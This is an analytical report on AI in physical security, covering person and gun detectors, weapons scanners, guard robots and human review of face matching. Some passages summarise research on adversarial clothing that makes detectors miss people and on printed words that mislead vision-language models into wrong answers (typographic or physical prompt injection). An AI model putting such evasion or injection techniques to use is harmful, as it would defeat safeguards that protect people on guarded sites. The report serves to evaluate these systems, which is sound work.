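Clothing patterns designed to fool one detector vary widely in how well they work against others. In *VFACamou*, Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026) designed clothing to hide people from drones. A pattern made for Faster R-CNN caused that detector to miss 93% of simulated figures. The same pattern defeated YOLOv9 56% of the time and YOLOv3 40%. A second pattern, made for YOLOv8, defeated that detector 67% of the time but YOLOv9 only 14%. Two older designs tested on YOLOv9 worked in about one in a thousand images.

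Newer software can still be vulnerable. Wang and colleagues found that a pattern made for YOLOv8, from 2023, caused YOLO26, from 2026, to miss 63% of figures. *Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026) reports a mean drop of about 0.37 in average precision across several YOLO versions, compared with reference patterns. This measure runs from 0 to 1 and reflects both missed people and false detections, so the loss is substantial.

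*A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods* (2025) reports that one set of printed clothes defeated several defences against adversarial patterns in physical tests. The researchers chose whole outfits because the size of a pattern affects how well defences work against it. Adding a thermal camera may not solve the problem, even though ink does not change body heat. Wang and colleagues cite work by Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) on clothing that evades detectors that combine visible and thermal images.

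The experiments used general-purpose detectors, not finished security products, which may add motion sensing or tracking. They are still strong evidence that a person detector should not be a site's only defence against a prepared intruder. The clothes would not get an intruder past a locked door or a fence sensor that detects vibrations, and woodland colours would attract attention in an office corridor.

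### Software that reads the scene

A vision-language model takes an image and a written question and answers in words. A guard could ask whether anyone is carrying a ladder towards the fence, without the site having to collect and label pictures of ladders. The model might also describe "a cardboard box moving across the grass", which a detector limited to people and vehicles has no label for.

Their ability to read also creates a weakness. *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how visible words in a scene can disproportionately influence a model's answer. In what researchers call a typographic attack, words on a sign or sticker can lead the model to name an object by the text instead of its appearance.

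The effect is common among general models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites tests of 99 vision-language models on the SCAM benchmark, in which misleading text reduced accuracy by 26% on average. Digitally added text had much the same effect as real handwriting. An attack method called SceneTAP placed words where they looked natural, and these still misled leading models after printing. However, *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models* notes that earlier methods often suit only one task and work poorly when physical conditions vary.

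The benchmark tested general models, not guard products, so its 26% figure doesn't estimate how many intruders a product would miss. People also make this kind of mistake, such as when a guard lets someone through because their jacket is marked "SECURITY". The danger depends on what the site lets the model do. If the model can only add alarms to those from an ordinary detector, misleading text can waste a guard's time but cannot hide an intruder the detector has found. If the model can cancel alarms, a few printed words might be enough to hide that intruder.

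### A gun has to be in view

Finding a gun on camera is harder than finding a person, mainly because a gun is smaller. If an image 1,920 pixels wide covers a hallway 10 metres across, a 20-centimetre pistol is about 38 pixels long. If the same image covers 40 metres of a cafeteria, the pistol is about 10 pixels long, or about 3 if the software reduces the image to 640 pixels wide before analysing it. A phone or wallet of the same size may then look identical.

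*Accurate and Efficient Two-Stage Gun Detection in Video* (2025) lists poor video, changing light and similar-looking objects as further difficulties. It proposes first deciding whether a clip contains a gun, then locating the gun in the frames. In *Gun Detection Using Combined Human Pose and Weapon Appearance*, Rastogi (2025) suggests using a person's posture as an extra clue, since someone aiming a pistol holds their arms differently from someone holding a phone.

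Training images are also hard to get, because few schools have footage of real gunmen. Rastogi's sources include a database of guns in films, as well as AI-generated images. Film guns are usually well lit and close to the camera, so a detector trained on them may miss a gun in a dim corridor.

Undark's *As More Schools Turn to AI Weapons Detection, Questions Persist* names Omnilert, VOLT AI and ZeroEyes as the main suppliers. Their software runs on a school's existing cameras. When it labels something as a gun, it sends the image to a person, and if that person agrees, the school or police receive an alert. Musa reports in *This AI technology was supposed to detect guns in school* that Omnilert claims its software detects a visible gun in under a second and, in most cases, starts an emergency response in under 20 seconds.

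Omnilert's system was running at Antioch High School in Nashville on 22 January 2025 when a 17-year-old student opened fire in the cafeteria. He killed another student and then himself. According to Axios' *Nashville reels after shooting at Antioch High School* (2025), a district spokesman said the AI connected to the cameras had failed to detect the pistol. The district had spent about $1 million on the software.

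The district said the failure happened because the gunman was too far from the cameras. Omnilert believes the gun was hidden until the shooting began. In a statement printed in WPLN News' *He survived the Antioch High shooting*, the company said its software ran on about a quarter of the school's cameras, including one in the cafeteria that pointed at another part of the room. That camera later raised an alert when police entered with guns drawn, which supports the claim that the software was working.

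A wounded student, Antonyous Henin, is suing Omnilert, and his lawyer calls what happened a failure of AI. Omnilert has an interest in blaming the choice of cameras, which it says the district and the school made. But the district also says the software had no usable view of the gun, so a more accurate detector on the same cameras would probably have made no difference.

Undark reports that the gunman fired ten shots within 17 seconds. Omnilert allows its system up to 20 seconds to start a response. If the pistol first became visible when he started shooting, a system that took the full 20 seconds would have started the response after the last shot. An alert could still have told police where to go, but it could not have prevented the shooting.

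The chance of a warning before an attack depends on more than the detection rate that vendors like to advertise:

chance of early warning = share of places covered × chance that the gun is visible beforehand × detection rate for visible guns

Suppose that cameras cover a quarter of the site, as at Antioch, that 30% of gunmen show their weapon before attacking, and that the software detects 90% of visible guns. If the three are independent, the chance of an early warning is about 7%. Perfect software would raise it only to 7.5%, while covering the whole site would raise it to 27%. The 30% and 90% figures are invented, but the calculation shows why a school should ask about camera positions before comparing detectors. Nashville's schools have since put the software on more cameras and added walk-through scanners, which can find hidden weapons.

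### Scanners at the entrance

Walk-through scanners check everyone who enters for weapons, including concealed ones. The best-known scanner marketed as AI is Evolv Express. In a statement on the government's case against its manufacturer, Evolv, Commissioner Andrew Ferguson of the US Federal Trade Commission says the scanner uses electromagnetic fields to sense the size, shape and composition of concealed objects. Software then classifies each object as a weapon or not. Evolv advertised that visitors could walk through without emptying their pockets or taking off their backpacks.

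Phones, keys and laptops contain metal too, so the scanner needs a sensitivity setting, which works much like a threshold. In November 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged that Evolv had misled customers by claiming that Express would detect all weapons and ignore harmless belongings. In October 2022 a student brought a seven-inch knife into a school past the scanners and stabbed another student. When officials there raised the sensitivity, the false alarm rate reached 50%. At that rate, a school of 1,000 students would have to search about 500 bags every morning, which would take more than four hours of staff time at 30 seconds a bag.

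Evolv settled under an agreement that forbids it to misrepresent its products' performance and required it to let certain schools cancel contracts. In SecurityInfoWatch's *Evolv announces resolution of FTC inquiry* (2024), the company said that it disagreed with the allegations and had admitted no wrongdoing, and that the FTC had not challenged the technology's "fundamental effectiveness". The settlement therefore does not prove that the scanner is useless, but it does mean that a buyer should see test results for both missed weapons and false alarms at the same sensitivity setting.

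New York City tried the scanners in its subway in the summer of 2024. CBS News reported Mayor Eric Adams's prediction that every turnstile would eventually be able to identify a gun. The police published no results for two months, until City & State (2024) wrote about the lack of data. They had made 2,749 scans at 20 stations over 30 days, which turned up 12 knives, no guns and 118 false positives.

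AI-powered scanners in the New York subway set off 130 alarms and found 12 knives and no guns, though the city had promoted them as gun scanners. If each knife set off an alarm, about 9% of the alarms concerned a weapon. ABC News' *AI-powered weapons scanners used in NYC subway found zero guns* adds that the police did not say in their statement how long each screening took, how many officers were needed or how many riders refused.

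The Legal Aid Society, which had opposed the trial, called it "objectively a failure". It was a poor trial, but finding no guns does not show that the scanner misses them. If one rider in 3,000 carried a gun, even a perfect scanner would find none in 2,749 scans about 40% of the time. The police would have needed testers carrying known weapons to measure the detection rate. The false positive rate of 4.29% is more informative. At a station entrance with 10,000 riders a day, that rate would mean about 430 needless stops daily.

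Schools report mixed experiences with weapons scanners. NBC Chicago found that scanners in Rockford, Illinois, which cost the district more than $2.5 million, detected five knives but repeatedly raised alarms over laptops. Undark reports that in January 2025, Evolv's technology led to the arrest of a student with a loaded gun in his backpack. Some Utah schools value the scanners as a deterrent, according to KSL's *FTC settles with weapons detector company used in Utah schools*. Deterrence is plausible, since a student who expects a scan may leave a weapon at home, but counts of weapons found and alarms raised can't measure it.

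### Searching for weapons with Wi-Fi

The newest approach is meant to find hidden weapons without a scanner lane or a line of sight. CurvePoint, a company that grew out of Carnegie Mellon University, places small radio sensors near school doors. People and the objects they carry change how Wi-Fi signals travel around an entrance, and the company's software, Wi-AI, is trained to detect patterns in those changes that are associated with weapons. CurvePoint (2026) says in a press release that the system can work in crowded doorways, where a camera's view is often blocked. The sensors' own cameras are used only for installation, calibration and, if the school asks, checking an alert.

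Radio waves also reflect off harmless metal, and moving crowds disturb them further. Hempfield Area High School in Pennsylvania was one of the schools that agreed to help train the system. TechSpot's *Pennsylvania high school disables AI weapons detector* (2026) reported in November that the school had switched it off because it confused weapons with binders, metal water bottles and battery packs. The district had hoped for 95% accuracy, but its superintendent, Mark Holtzman, said the result was "not near 95%".

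CurvePoint's chief executive, Skip Smith, replied that Hempfield was a test site, not an operational deployment, and blamed environmental conditions for the unreliable results. CBS News' *Hempfield Area School District delays rollout of AI weapon detection system* describes the project as on hold, and Holtzman has said the district is open to further tests. The district used the pilot properly, since it kept its old detector running while it tried an unproven one and stopped when the results were poor. CurvePoint's marketing is harder to defend, because in March the company announced a contract for "real-time threat detection" at four doors of another Pennsylvania high school, yet by November Smith said it was not supporting any operational deployments.

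The 95% accuracy target was also a poor one. Accuracy normally means the share of all decisions that are correct, so a detector that never raises an alarm is 100% accurate on a day when nobody brings a weapon. A detector that was right about 95% of 2,000 unarmed students would raise 100 false alarms in a morning. The district would have done better to set separate limits for missed weapons and false alarms. For now it relies on OpenGate, a conventional walk-through detector, and in September it approved spending about $121,000 on five more for its elementary schools.

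### Seven false alarms a day

Even a detector that almost never makes a mistake can overwhelm a large site. Suppose a school district has 7,000 cameras and each raises a false gun alarm once in 1,000 days. At ten frames a second, that is one false alarm in 864 million frames. The district would still get

7,000 / 1,000 = 7 false alarms a day

Seven false alarms a day add up to about 5,100 in two years. If one visible gun appears in that time, then even if the software detects it, only about one alarm in 5,100 is real, the same predictive value calculated earlier for a much rarer threat. Police can't go to a school seven times a day, so the alarms must be filtered.

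If a trained reviewer checked every alarm, dismissing 99% of the false ones and passing on 95% of the real ones, about 51 false alarms would reach the police over two years, or one every two weeks. About one police call in 50 would involve a real gun, a hundred times the share without the reviewer. But police would still arrive at schools dozens of times expecting a gunman because of objects like the clarinet and the bag of chips that Undark mentions.

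At 15 seconds an alarm, the reviewer would spend only about 21 hours checking alarms over the two years. The expense comes from keeping somebody ready at every moment, which is a good reason for many customers to share a review centre. A centre serving 100 districts of this size would receive 700 false alarms a day, about one every two minutes, and alarms for roughly 50 real guns a year. That would be enough to keep its staff in practice, whereas a reviewer in one district might wait two years to see a real gun.

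Human reviewers can't catch a gun that the software misses. ZeroEyes told Undark that its reviewers never see live feeds and that their screens stay blank until the software identifies a gun. This protects students' privacy, but it also means that every real alarm a reviewer wrongly dismisses adds to the software's misses. If the software detects 90% of visible guns and the reviewer confirms 95% of those, together they detect 85.5%. The reviewer also adds a delay. Undark reports a claim that the whole process, from capturing the image to sending officers, takes less than five seconds, which leaves very little time for careful judgement.

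A stricter threshold would reduce false alarms but miss more real guns, particularly small or briefly visible ones. Vendors who advertise a low false alarm rate should also report the detection rate at the same threshold and the kind of footage used to measure it.

### The case for an earlier warning

Vendors argue that school cameras usually help only investigators reviewing footage after an attack, whereas software that watches continuously could alert staff to lock doors and show police exactly where the gunman is. The argument is strongest when an attacker approaches from outside with a visible weapon. Nashville's district spokesman said the software would have raised an alarm and improved the response to the city's Covenant School shooting in 2023. That is reasonable, though nobody can test it. CurvePoint makes a similar case for sensing weapons at the door, before anyone draws them.

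Independent evidence shows that detectors sometimes find real weapons. Carder (2026), in *Can AI Technology Really Stop School Violence Before It Happens?*, mentions a district whose system identified six firearms. ZeroEyes's own figure of more than 1,000 guns is harder to use because it includes fake ones. Neither count includes weapons the software missed, so neither gives a detection rate.

There is much less evidence that finding weapons this way prevents shootings, and Undark found little or none that was empirical. Beidi Dong, a criminologist at George Mason University, told Undark that the algorithms work well from a scientific standpoint but that nobody yet knows how well they perform in real settings. Chad Marlow of the American Civil Liberties Union told CNN that such systems have "zero chance" of preventing a school shooting, because most attackers hide the weapon until shortly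 before they use it. "Zero" is too strong, because some attackers arrive with a gun in view, but his reason fits what happened at Antioch.

School shootings are rare enough that a single district could use a detector for decades without learning whether it prevents them. The district could more easily measure whether the detector alerts staff faster than a phone call or a panic button does. The money for software on thousands of cameras could instead pay for door locks, scanners or counsellors. Marlow and Marc Zimmerman, a firearm-injury researcher at the University of Michigan, told CNN that there is data to support counselling but not gun detection.

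Person detection at a closed perimeter is more likely to prove useful than weapon detection. Hardly anyone should be inside the fence at night, a person appears much larger on camera than a pistol, and a guard may have minutes to respond before an intruder reaches a building. The site can also easily test the whole system by having its own staff climb the fence and asking some of them to crawl.

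## Robots as guards and how people respond to them

A guard robot carries cameras and detection software around a patrol route, so unlike a fixed camera, it can move closer for a better look at a person inside the fence. The robots companies use mostly watch and report, and people decide what to do next. Researchers have also tested how the public would react to a robot with far more authority, one that checks badges at an entrance and uses force on someone it refuses to admit.

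### Patrolling and reporting

The American company Knightscope makes a patrol robot called the K5, which is about 1.5 metres tall and weighs about 180 kilograms. It films in every direction, detects people and unusual heat, and has an intercom. *Would I Feel More Secure With a Robot?* (Marcu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports that Knightscope's customers use its robots in car parks, airports, hospitals, hotels and factories. *Trusting Robocop* (Gallimore, Lyons and colleagues, 2019) explains that the K5 patrols a set area on its own and sends its data to human analysts, who make the decisions. The paper adds that Knightscope did not design its robots to apprehend or confront suspects.

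The division of work between robot and person looks very different in commercial use and in experiments:

| Act | Who or what performs it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Patrolling a set area | The robot | Commercial use |
| Detecting people and unusual heat | The robot's software | Commercial use |
| Deciding what a detection means | A human analyst | Commercial use |
| Talking with a visitor | A person, over the intercom | A listed feature of the K5 |
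| Checking a badge and refusing entry | The robot | A staged video |
| Using a non-lethal weapon | The robot | A staged video |

Some guard robots are less autonomous than the K5. A person steers a teleoperated robot from a safe distance and makes every decision for it. A visitor who meets a robot in a corridor cannot easily tell whether it is teleoperated.

A list of customers shows that organisations bought or rented the robots, but not that the robots caught anyone. Public reaction is better documented. Marcu and colleagues cite a report that women passengers and security staff at New York's LaGuardia airport found the Knightscope robots there creepy. The New York Police Department cancelled its contract for Digidog, a four-legged robot from Boston Dynamics, after a public backlash over surveillance.

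Forecasts and general statements are weaker evidence that security robots are in use. Marcu and colleagues quote a forecast that the world market for these robots would grow from $1.62 billion in 2017 to $3.68 billion by 2026. *Trusting Security Robotic Authority* (2026) refers to their "growing deployment". Even if both are right, more robots on patrol would not mean that robots had taken over decisions at the gate.

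A patrol robot's one real advantage over a fixed camera is that it can move closer to what it sees. A pistol that is 10 pixels long in a view 40 metres across would be about 40 pixels long if the robot moved close enough to narrow the view to 10 metres. But the robot can only be in one place at a time. Suppose it passes each stretch of fence every 20 minutes, sees only the stretch beside it, and an intruder needs 5 minutes to climb over and get out of sight. The robot would catch the intruder about one time in four, and less often if the intruder had studied its route. It is therefore better used to check alarms from fixed sensors than to replace those sensors.

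### A robot that turns a visitor away

Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and colleagues have run a series of online studies about an armed robot at a checkpoint. Gallimore and colleagues used a two-minute video with a real robot and three actors. Two men show their badges, and the robot tells them to go in. It refuses a third man and directs him to the main security office. He looks confused and approaches the robot, which gives him a final warning. When he comes closer to scan his badge again, the robot signals that it has authority to use force and shines a high-intensity strobe light at him until he covers his eyes and retreats.

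The researchers deliberately left it unclear whether the man or the robot was at fault. They recruited 200 participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. The participants then rated how willing they would be to rely on the robot, as well as its ability, its benevolence (whether it had people's interests at heart) and its integrity.

Women reported more trust than men, with an average score of 3.89 against 3.39. They also rated the robot higher for ability (4.73 against 4.30 on a seven-point scale) and benevolence (3.11 against 2.62), but the difference in integrity was not statistically significant. These effects are small. The test statistic implies that a randomly chosen woman from the sample would have a higher trust score than a randomly chosen man about 60% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. Both sexes rated the robot's benevolence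 below the middle of the scale.

Gallimore and colleagues suggest several explanations, including that women may have seen the robot as an impartial guard. A simpler explanation, which they also raise, is that male viewers may have found it easier to imagine themselves as the man in the strobe light, because all three visitors in the video were men and the robot had a male voice. A second video with a woman in that role would help settle the question.

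Participants also rated, from 1 to 5, how much they would like to see such a robot in eleven settings. These are the averages for nine of them:

| Setting | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military installation | 3.46 | 3.48 | 3.41 |
| Forward operating base | 3.24 | 3.21 | 3.33 |
| Government building | 3.06 | 2.96 | 3.22 |
| Police station | 2.89 | 2.82 | 3.01 |
| High-crime neighbourhood | 2.74 | 2.76 | 2.70 |
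| College campus | 2.57 | 2.44 | 2.78 |
| Hospital | 2.40 | 2.26 | 2.64 |
| Low-crime neighbourhood | 2.19 | 2.14 | 2.26 |
| Home | 2.00 | 1.90 | 2.16 |

Only the top three settings scored above the middle of the scale, and the preference for military over public use was strong. Men and women did not differ on the combined scores for military or public use. Their scores did differ for hospitals and for campuses, but eleven independent comparisons have a 43% chance of producing at least one "significant" difference even if no real differences exist, so those two results need repeating.

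In *Trusting Autonomous Security Robots* (2021), Lyons and colleagues divided 320 people among eight versions of a similar scene that varied the robot's reliability and its "stated social intent", meaning what people were told about the aims behind its behaviour. Reliability affected both trust in the robot and judgements of its trustworthiness. Stated intent affected judgements of trustworthiness, but the study does not report an effect on trust. Participants again favoured military over public use.

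People's trust depended on reliability, which is reassuring because a public that trusted reliable and unreliable robots equally would be no check on the unreliable ones. The effect of stated intent is less reassuring, because describing a robot's aims doesn't make its badge reader more accurate. The researchers suggest that publishing such descriptions could increase public acceptance, but a site could use the same finding to win approval for a robot that often turns away people it should admit.

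In *The Role of Decision Authority and Stated Social Intent*, Lyons, Jessup and Vo (2024) described a robot's intent to 340 participants as either benevolent or self-protective, and varied how much authority it had to make its own decisions. People trusted the benevolent robot more. The effect of intent depended on the robot's authority, and the researchers conclude that intent may matter most when the robot can choose whether to act on it. That makes sense, because a robot that only carries out a guard's orders has little opportunity to act on its own aims.

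Trust also depends on the person watching. Lyons, Nam and colleagues (2020), in *The Role of Individual Differences as Predictors of Trust*, showed 316 people the robot using its weapon and measured their perfect automation schema, which has two parts: a high expectation that machines will perform almost perfectly, and an all-or-none belief that a machine that makes one mistake is no good. Both parts helped predict trust in the robot, as did the personality trait of agreeableness. High expectations, agreeableness and intellect also predicted a desire to use such robots in both public and military settings, but all-or-none beliefs did not independently predict it.

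These are correlations, so they don't show that changing someone's beliefs about machines would change their trust in a guard robot. But a survey's result does depend partly on who answers it. A manager who expects machines to be nearly perfect may approve a robot that the people who have to pass it every day would reject.

### A robot at a dormitory door

A robot can also threaten a building's security by persuading someone to let it in. *Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested this at two Harvard University dormitories on evenings in March 2016. Residents needed a card to enter, and signs warned them not to let others in behind them. Less than a week earlier, students had received an email about thieves following residents in.

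The researchers had a hidden operator control a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot. As people approached, it asked, "Would you let me in?" It could not get through unless someone held the door or pressed the wheelchair-access button. In some trials the robot stood inside and asked to leave. In others it carried a box of cookies and the branding of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company with its own website.

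| The robot's request | Individuals who helped | Groups that helped |
|---|---|---|
| To leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| To enter, with no disguise | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| To enter, as a delivery robot | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

Booth and colleagues expected people to be more careful about letting the robot in than letting it out. Individuals helped it leave about twice as often as they helped it enter (4 of 10 compared with 3 of 16), but the difference was not statistically significant, and the paper concludes that they were "as likely" to do one as the other. That conclusion is too strong, because an experiment with so few people could easily have missed a real difference. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true rates that fit a result, runs from 12% to 74% for leaving and from 4% to 46% for entering. Lone students may have been much more careful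 about entry, or hardly more careful at all.

The effect of the delivery disguise is harder to attribute to chance. Most individuals ignored the plain robot, and many said they couldn't tell what it was for. When it carried a box of cookies, its purpose was obvious, and about three-quarters of individuals let it in. The cookies removed the uncertainty that had made people hesitate, but they were not evidence that the robot had permission to enter.

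Groups were also significantly more likely to help than individuals (71% compared with 19%). Booth and colleagues suggest that people in groups suppress their doubts and feel reassured by each other's presence. Part of the difference may be because only one person needs to open the door. Most groups in the study were pairs, and if each person had an independent 19% chance of opening the door, a pair would open it 34% of the time. That is well below 71%, so being in a group probably did make people less careful, but the effect is smaller than the gap between 19% and 71%.

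In 15 of the 72 trials, participants mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of those they helped it anyway. Participants helped in 29 of the other 57 trials. The difference was not quite statistically significant, and the interviews may have exaggerated it. The researchers asked people who helped what concerns they had, but asked those who refused why they had not let the robot through, so the helpers were more directly invited to mention a fear. Even so, it is worrying that people who suspected a bomb so rarely refused to help. Booth and colleagues suggest that students may have assumed someone else would deal with the danger.

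A robot that gets inside can do harm without stealing anything. The TurtleBot sent live video and sound to its operator, who could look around the building and listen without entering it. Even the best face reader would not keep the robot out, because an authorised resident opens the door. People who tailgate exploit the same weakness, and may do so better than robots. Booth and colleagues cite a US government report in which undercover agents followed airport employees into restricted areas in 71 of 75 attempts, though this was around 1999, when airport security was less strict.

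The result may not carry over to a laboratory or a military base. The participants were mostly students, the robot was small and unusual, and some people filmed it for their friends. One woman said she let it in only to share the video. The novelty would wear off at a site where robots deliver parcels every day, but familiarity could make people even less likely to question one. Booth and colleagues expect that people would become more careful after a publicised break-in.

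A site can reduce the risk by making every delivery robot stop at a staffed reception, or by giving authorised robots a credential that the door can check. One group of students asked the TurtleBot whether it had a card to swipe, but let it in after it repeated its request. A credential would not eliminate the risk either, since researchers have shown that attackers can take control of commercially available robots.

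### What people say and what they do

The checkpoint studies asked people how much they would trust a robot, while the dormitory experiment recorded what people did. Viewers of the checkpoint video did not risk having a light shone in their eyes or being late for work. Gallimore and colleagues did not check whether viewers believed the robot could hurt someone, and they acknowledge that people might have responded differently to a robot in front of them.

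The dormitory experiment gives a rough measure of how closely people's stated trust matches their actions. Booth and colleagues found a correlation of 0.38 between people's ratings of their trust in autonomous systems and whether they had helped the robot. Squared, that means the ratings account for about 15% of the variation in helping. Even this may be too high, because people gave the ratings after the encounter, and someone who had just held a door for a robot might report more trust to be consistent.

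Behaviour can also be a misleading measure of trust. Booth and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which researchers staged an emergency and a robot offered to lead people out. All 26 participants followed it, including some who had already seen it take an obviously roundabout route. Several said its lighted sign, which called it an emergency guide robot, had made it seem legitimate. The participants may have trusted the robot, or assumed that whoever put it there knew what they were doing.

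People are less obedient to robots in some other settings. In an experiment described in IEEE Spectrum's *Study Suggests That You Will Obey Your Future Robot Boss*, 86% of participants obeyed a human in a lab coat and 46% obeyed Nao, a small and unthreatening robot. *Placing robots in positions of authority* (Cormier, Newman and colleagues, 2013) also found less obedience to a robot than to a human, but both accounts come from the same research group, so they shouldn't count as independent confirmation. IEEE Spectrum adds that participants sometimes assumed the robot was malfunctioning when it asked for something unusual. An honest employee might assume the same if a robot suddenly ordered them to leave.

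Marcu and colleagues review other experiments relevant to guarding. In one, half the participants followed a security robot's spoken instructions. In another, people cheated slightly more, and felt less guilty about it, with a robot in charge than with a human. In a third, an aggressive manner made little difference to whether people obeyed a security robot, though those who disobeyed felt less safe around it. A site that replaces a human guard with a robot may therefore lose some deterrence, and making the robot more threatening may not restore it.

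A security robot's appearance can lead people to trust it without any evidence that it works well. In 2020, Marcu and colleagues interviewed 17 people in the United States, none of whom had knowingly encountered a security robot. They showed the participants pictures of a K5 edited into an airport, a shopping mall, a grocery store, a playground and a residential street. One participant expected to feel comfortable near the robot because it looked "kind of expensive and well-made" and so would probably do its job well.

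The interviews are better evidence of what worries people than of how common each worry is. Participants expected robots to deter crime and help police respond sooner, and some thought a robot would be less likely than a human guard to be violent towards women. They also feared biased judgements, malfunctions, hacking and deeper social inequality. They accepted some surveillance in places with a higher risk of crime, but most objected to face recognition that could identify people who had done nothing wrong. The sample had no Black participants and nobody over 64, a serious gap in a study of policing technology, especially one conducted during that summer's protests over police violence.

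A major reason participants felt uneasy was that they didn't know who controlled the robot. They wondered aloud whether it was following fixed rules, making its own decisions or relaying those of an operator. A site could put a sign on the robot explaining how it is controlled and by whom, which would reassure people and let them know whom to contact with a complaint.

Better experiments would put people in front of a robot and record what they say and do. A recent study did this with Pepper, a humanoid robot designed to hold conversations. The researchers report in Fortune (2026) that 50 people talked and made joint decisions with the robot, which sometimes gave sound advice and sometimes interrupted or made illogical suggestions. People became more suspicious when it made mistakes, especially if it also gestured, nodded and made eye contact. According to Drexel University's *An Expressive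 Robot Has More to Lose When It Makes Mistakes*, the team also used video to record how often participants changed a decision to match the robot's suggestion. The same method would work at a checkpoint, although Pepper was not acting as a guard in this study.

Even a perfect measure of trust would not show how reliable a robot is. At the 2,000-person site described earlier, an employee passes the door 1,000 times a year. She would notice if a robot there often refused her, but she would almost never see it check an impostor. She would base her trust on how easily it let her in, so a robot that admitted everyone would seem excellent to her.

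*Rewarding Trust* (2025) examines whether people accept a security robot more readily if it can offer rewards. If rewards work, they would give people a reason to like the robot without making it better at checking badges. A site that wants calibrated trust, where people rely on the robot only as much as its performance justifies, would do better to publish the robot's error rates.

### Who answers for a wrong challenge

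The man in the checkpoint video stepped forward and tried again after a failed scan, as most employees would. The robot treated this as defiance. A human guard might have noticed that he looked confused and asked to see his badge.

A large site would face the same situation often. With the best matching software and the most favourable photographs, the 2,000-person site still wrongly rejects about 2,800 attempts a year. If the employee stepped forward as the man did after one in a hundred of these rejections, and a robot responded with force, it would use force on 28 honest employees a year. This would happen even if the robot followed its rules perfectly, because the error would have occurred at the reader. If all ten of the year's impostors also stepped forward, about three-quarters of the people it used force on would be innocent. At the error rate for unattended kiosk photographs, there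 would be 668 innocent people for the same ten impostors.

The robot can't be held responsible for such a mistake, so a person or organisation has to be. The supplier designed the badge check, the site chose the threshold and the rule for using force, and a clerk may have entered the employee's record wrongly. Each can blame another, much as Omnilert pointed to the choice of cameras after the shooting at Antioch High School. The site is the strongest candidate to answer to the visitor, because it decided to put an armed machine at its door and can stop using it the same day. It can pursue the supplier afterwards.

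Putting a human in charge of each use of force would make responsibility clearer, but only if that person can see the scene and has time to refuse. An operator who gets three seconds and a red "unauthorised" label will probably approve whatever the software proposes, a form of automation bias. The operator needs to know why the robot turned the visitor away, and a failed scan alone should never justify force.

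Members of the public see some of this risk even when the robot has no weapon. *Public perception of socially assistive robots for healthcare in the EU* reports a survey that included questions about robots barring entry to a building, for instance to someone with a fever or without a required mask. The median participant rated the threat to autonomy, safety, fairness and accountability as 3 out of 5, a medium level of concern. No other function in the survey scored higher on any measure.

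*Trusting Security Robotic Authority* studies how fairness affects trust in these robots, and its title names two kinds. Interactional fairness concerns how the robot treats a person, such as whether it is polite and gives a reason. Distributive fairness concerns whether outcomes are fair, such as whether the robot stops some groups more often than others. Marcu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people judged polite guard robots to be fairer and less intimidating, but a polite robot can still produce unfair outcomes if its face matcher confuses one group of employees more than another. A site has to count refusals by group to detect this problem.

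A visitor who thinks the robot is wrong needs a way to say so before the situation escalates. The robot should explain the refusal in plain words, show who operates it, and connect the visitor to a person who can check the record and open the door. It should also tell the visitor where to wait, so that standing still or stepping back does not look like disobedience. Someone who is deaf, or who doesn't speak the robot's language, needs the same information on a screen. The site should keep the video and the reader's log, because without them there would be little evidence to settle a later complaint.

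A robot guard should call a person before it does anything physical, because a complaint can restore someone's access but can't undo an injury. At most entrances, waiting for a guard adds little risk because the locked door already keeps a refused visitor out. A strobe light would only drive the visitor away a few minutes before a guard could arrive and ask what was wrong with his badge.

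## The person who reviews the machine's decision

Organisations that install automated screening systems usually promise that a person checks the result, and some laws require it. *Use-inspired basic research on individual differences in face identification* (2018) describes face readers at airports and borders as supervised by human operators who can override them. After a gun detector raised a false alarm at a Maryland school in 2025, superintendent Myriam Rogers said that the software looks for certain elements "and then humans have to verify them", according to CBS News' *A.I. gun detection false alarm at school*.

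Experiments on face matching give little support to the promise that a human reviewer will catch the machine's mistakes. People make many more mistakes than good software, and seeing the software's verdict sways them. In the experiments described here, a person helped by an accurate algorithm did worse than the algorithm alone. At the Maryland school, the reviewers caught the machine's mistake within two minutes, but armed police still came and handcuffed a student.

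### How well people match unfamiliar faces

Most people can recognise a friend even in a bad photograph, so they underestimate how hard it is to match a stranger to an identity card. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested thirty passport officers at the Sydney Passport Office. As each student came to an officer's desk, a laptop showed a photograph of either that student or a similar-looking one, and the officer had ten seconds to accept or reject it. The officers rejected 6% of the valid photographs and accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

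A real impostor might do better. The valid photographs were only a few days old, and the researchers had to choose each false one from a small, varied group of students, whereas a thief can look for a card whose owner resembles him.

The officers had done the job for more than eight years on average, but those with longer service were not measurably more accurate. On a standard test with pairs of photographs, the officers scored 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general population. White and colleagues suggest that officers rarely find out whether a decision was right and so cannot learn from their mistakes. Individual results ranged from officers who made no errors to others who scored below 70% on tasks where guessing would give 50%. A site would probably gain more by testing candidates for the job than by relying on their years of service.

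Reviewers do even worse when software searches a database and gives them a list of similar faces. *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software* (White, Dunn and colleagues, 2015) found that untrained people made mistakes on more than half of such lists. Passport officers who checked an average of 60 lists a day did no better. The task is hard because the software has already picked out the faces most likely to confuse someone. A badge office that searches for people enrolled twice, or for morphs, would give its clerks the same task, so it can't assume they will resolve doubtful cases correctly.

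### Rare impostors and long shifts

In most face-matching experiments, half the pairs show different people, but at a door hardly anyone is an impostor. People miss rare targets more often than common ones, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (Mueller, Hancock and colleagues, 2024) cites an experiment in which people missed 25% of mismatches when half the pairs were mismatches, and nearly 50% when only a tenth were. Other researchers have found the effect in professionals too.

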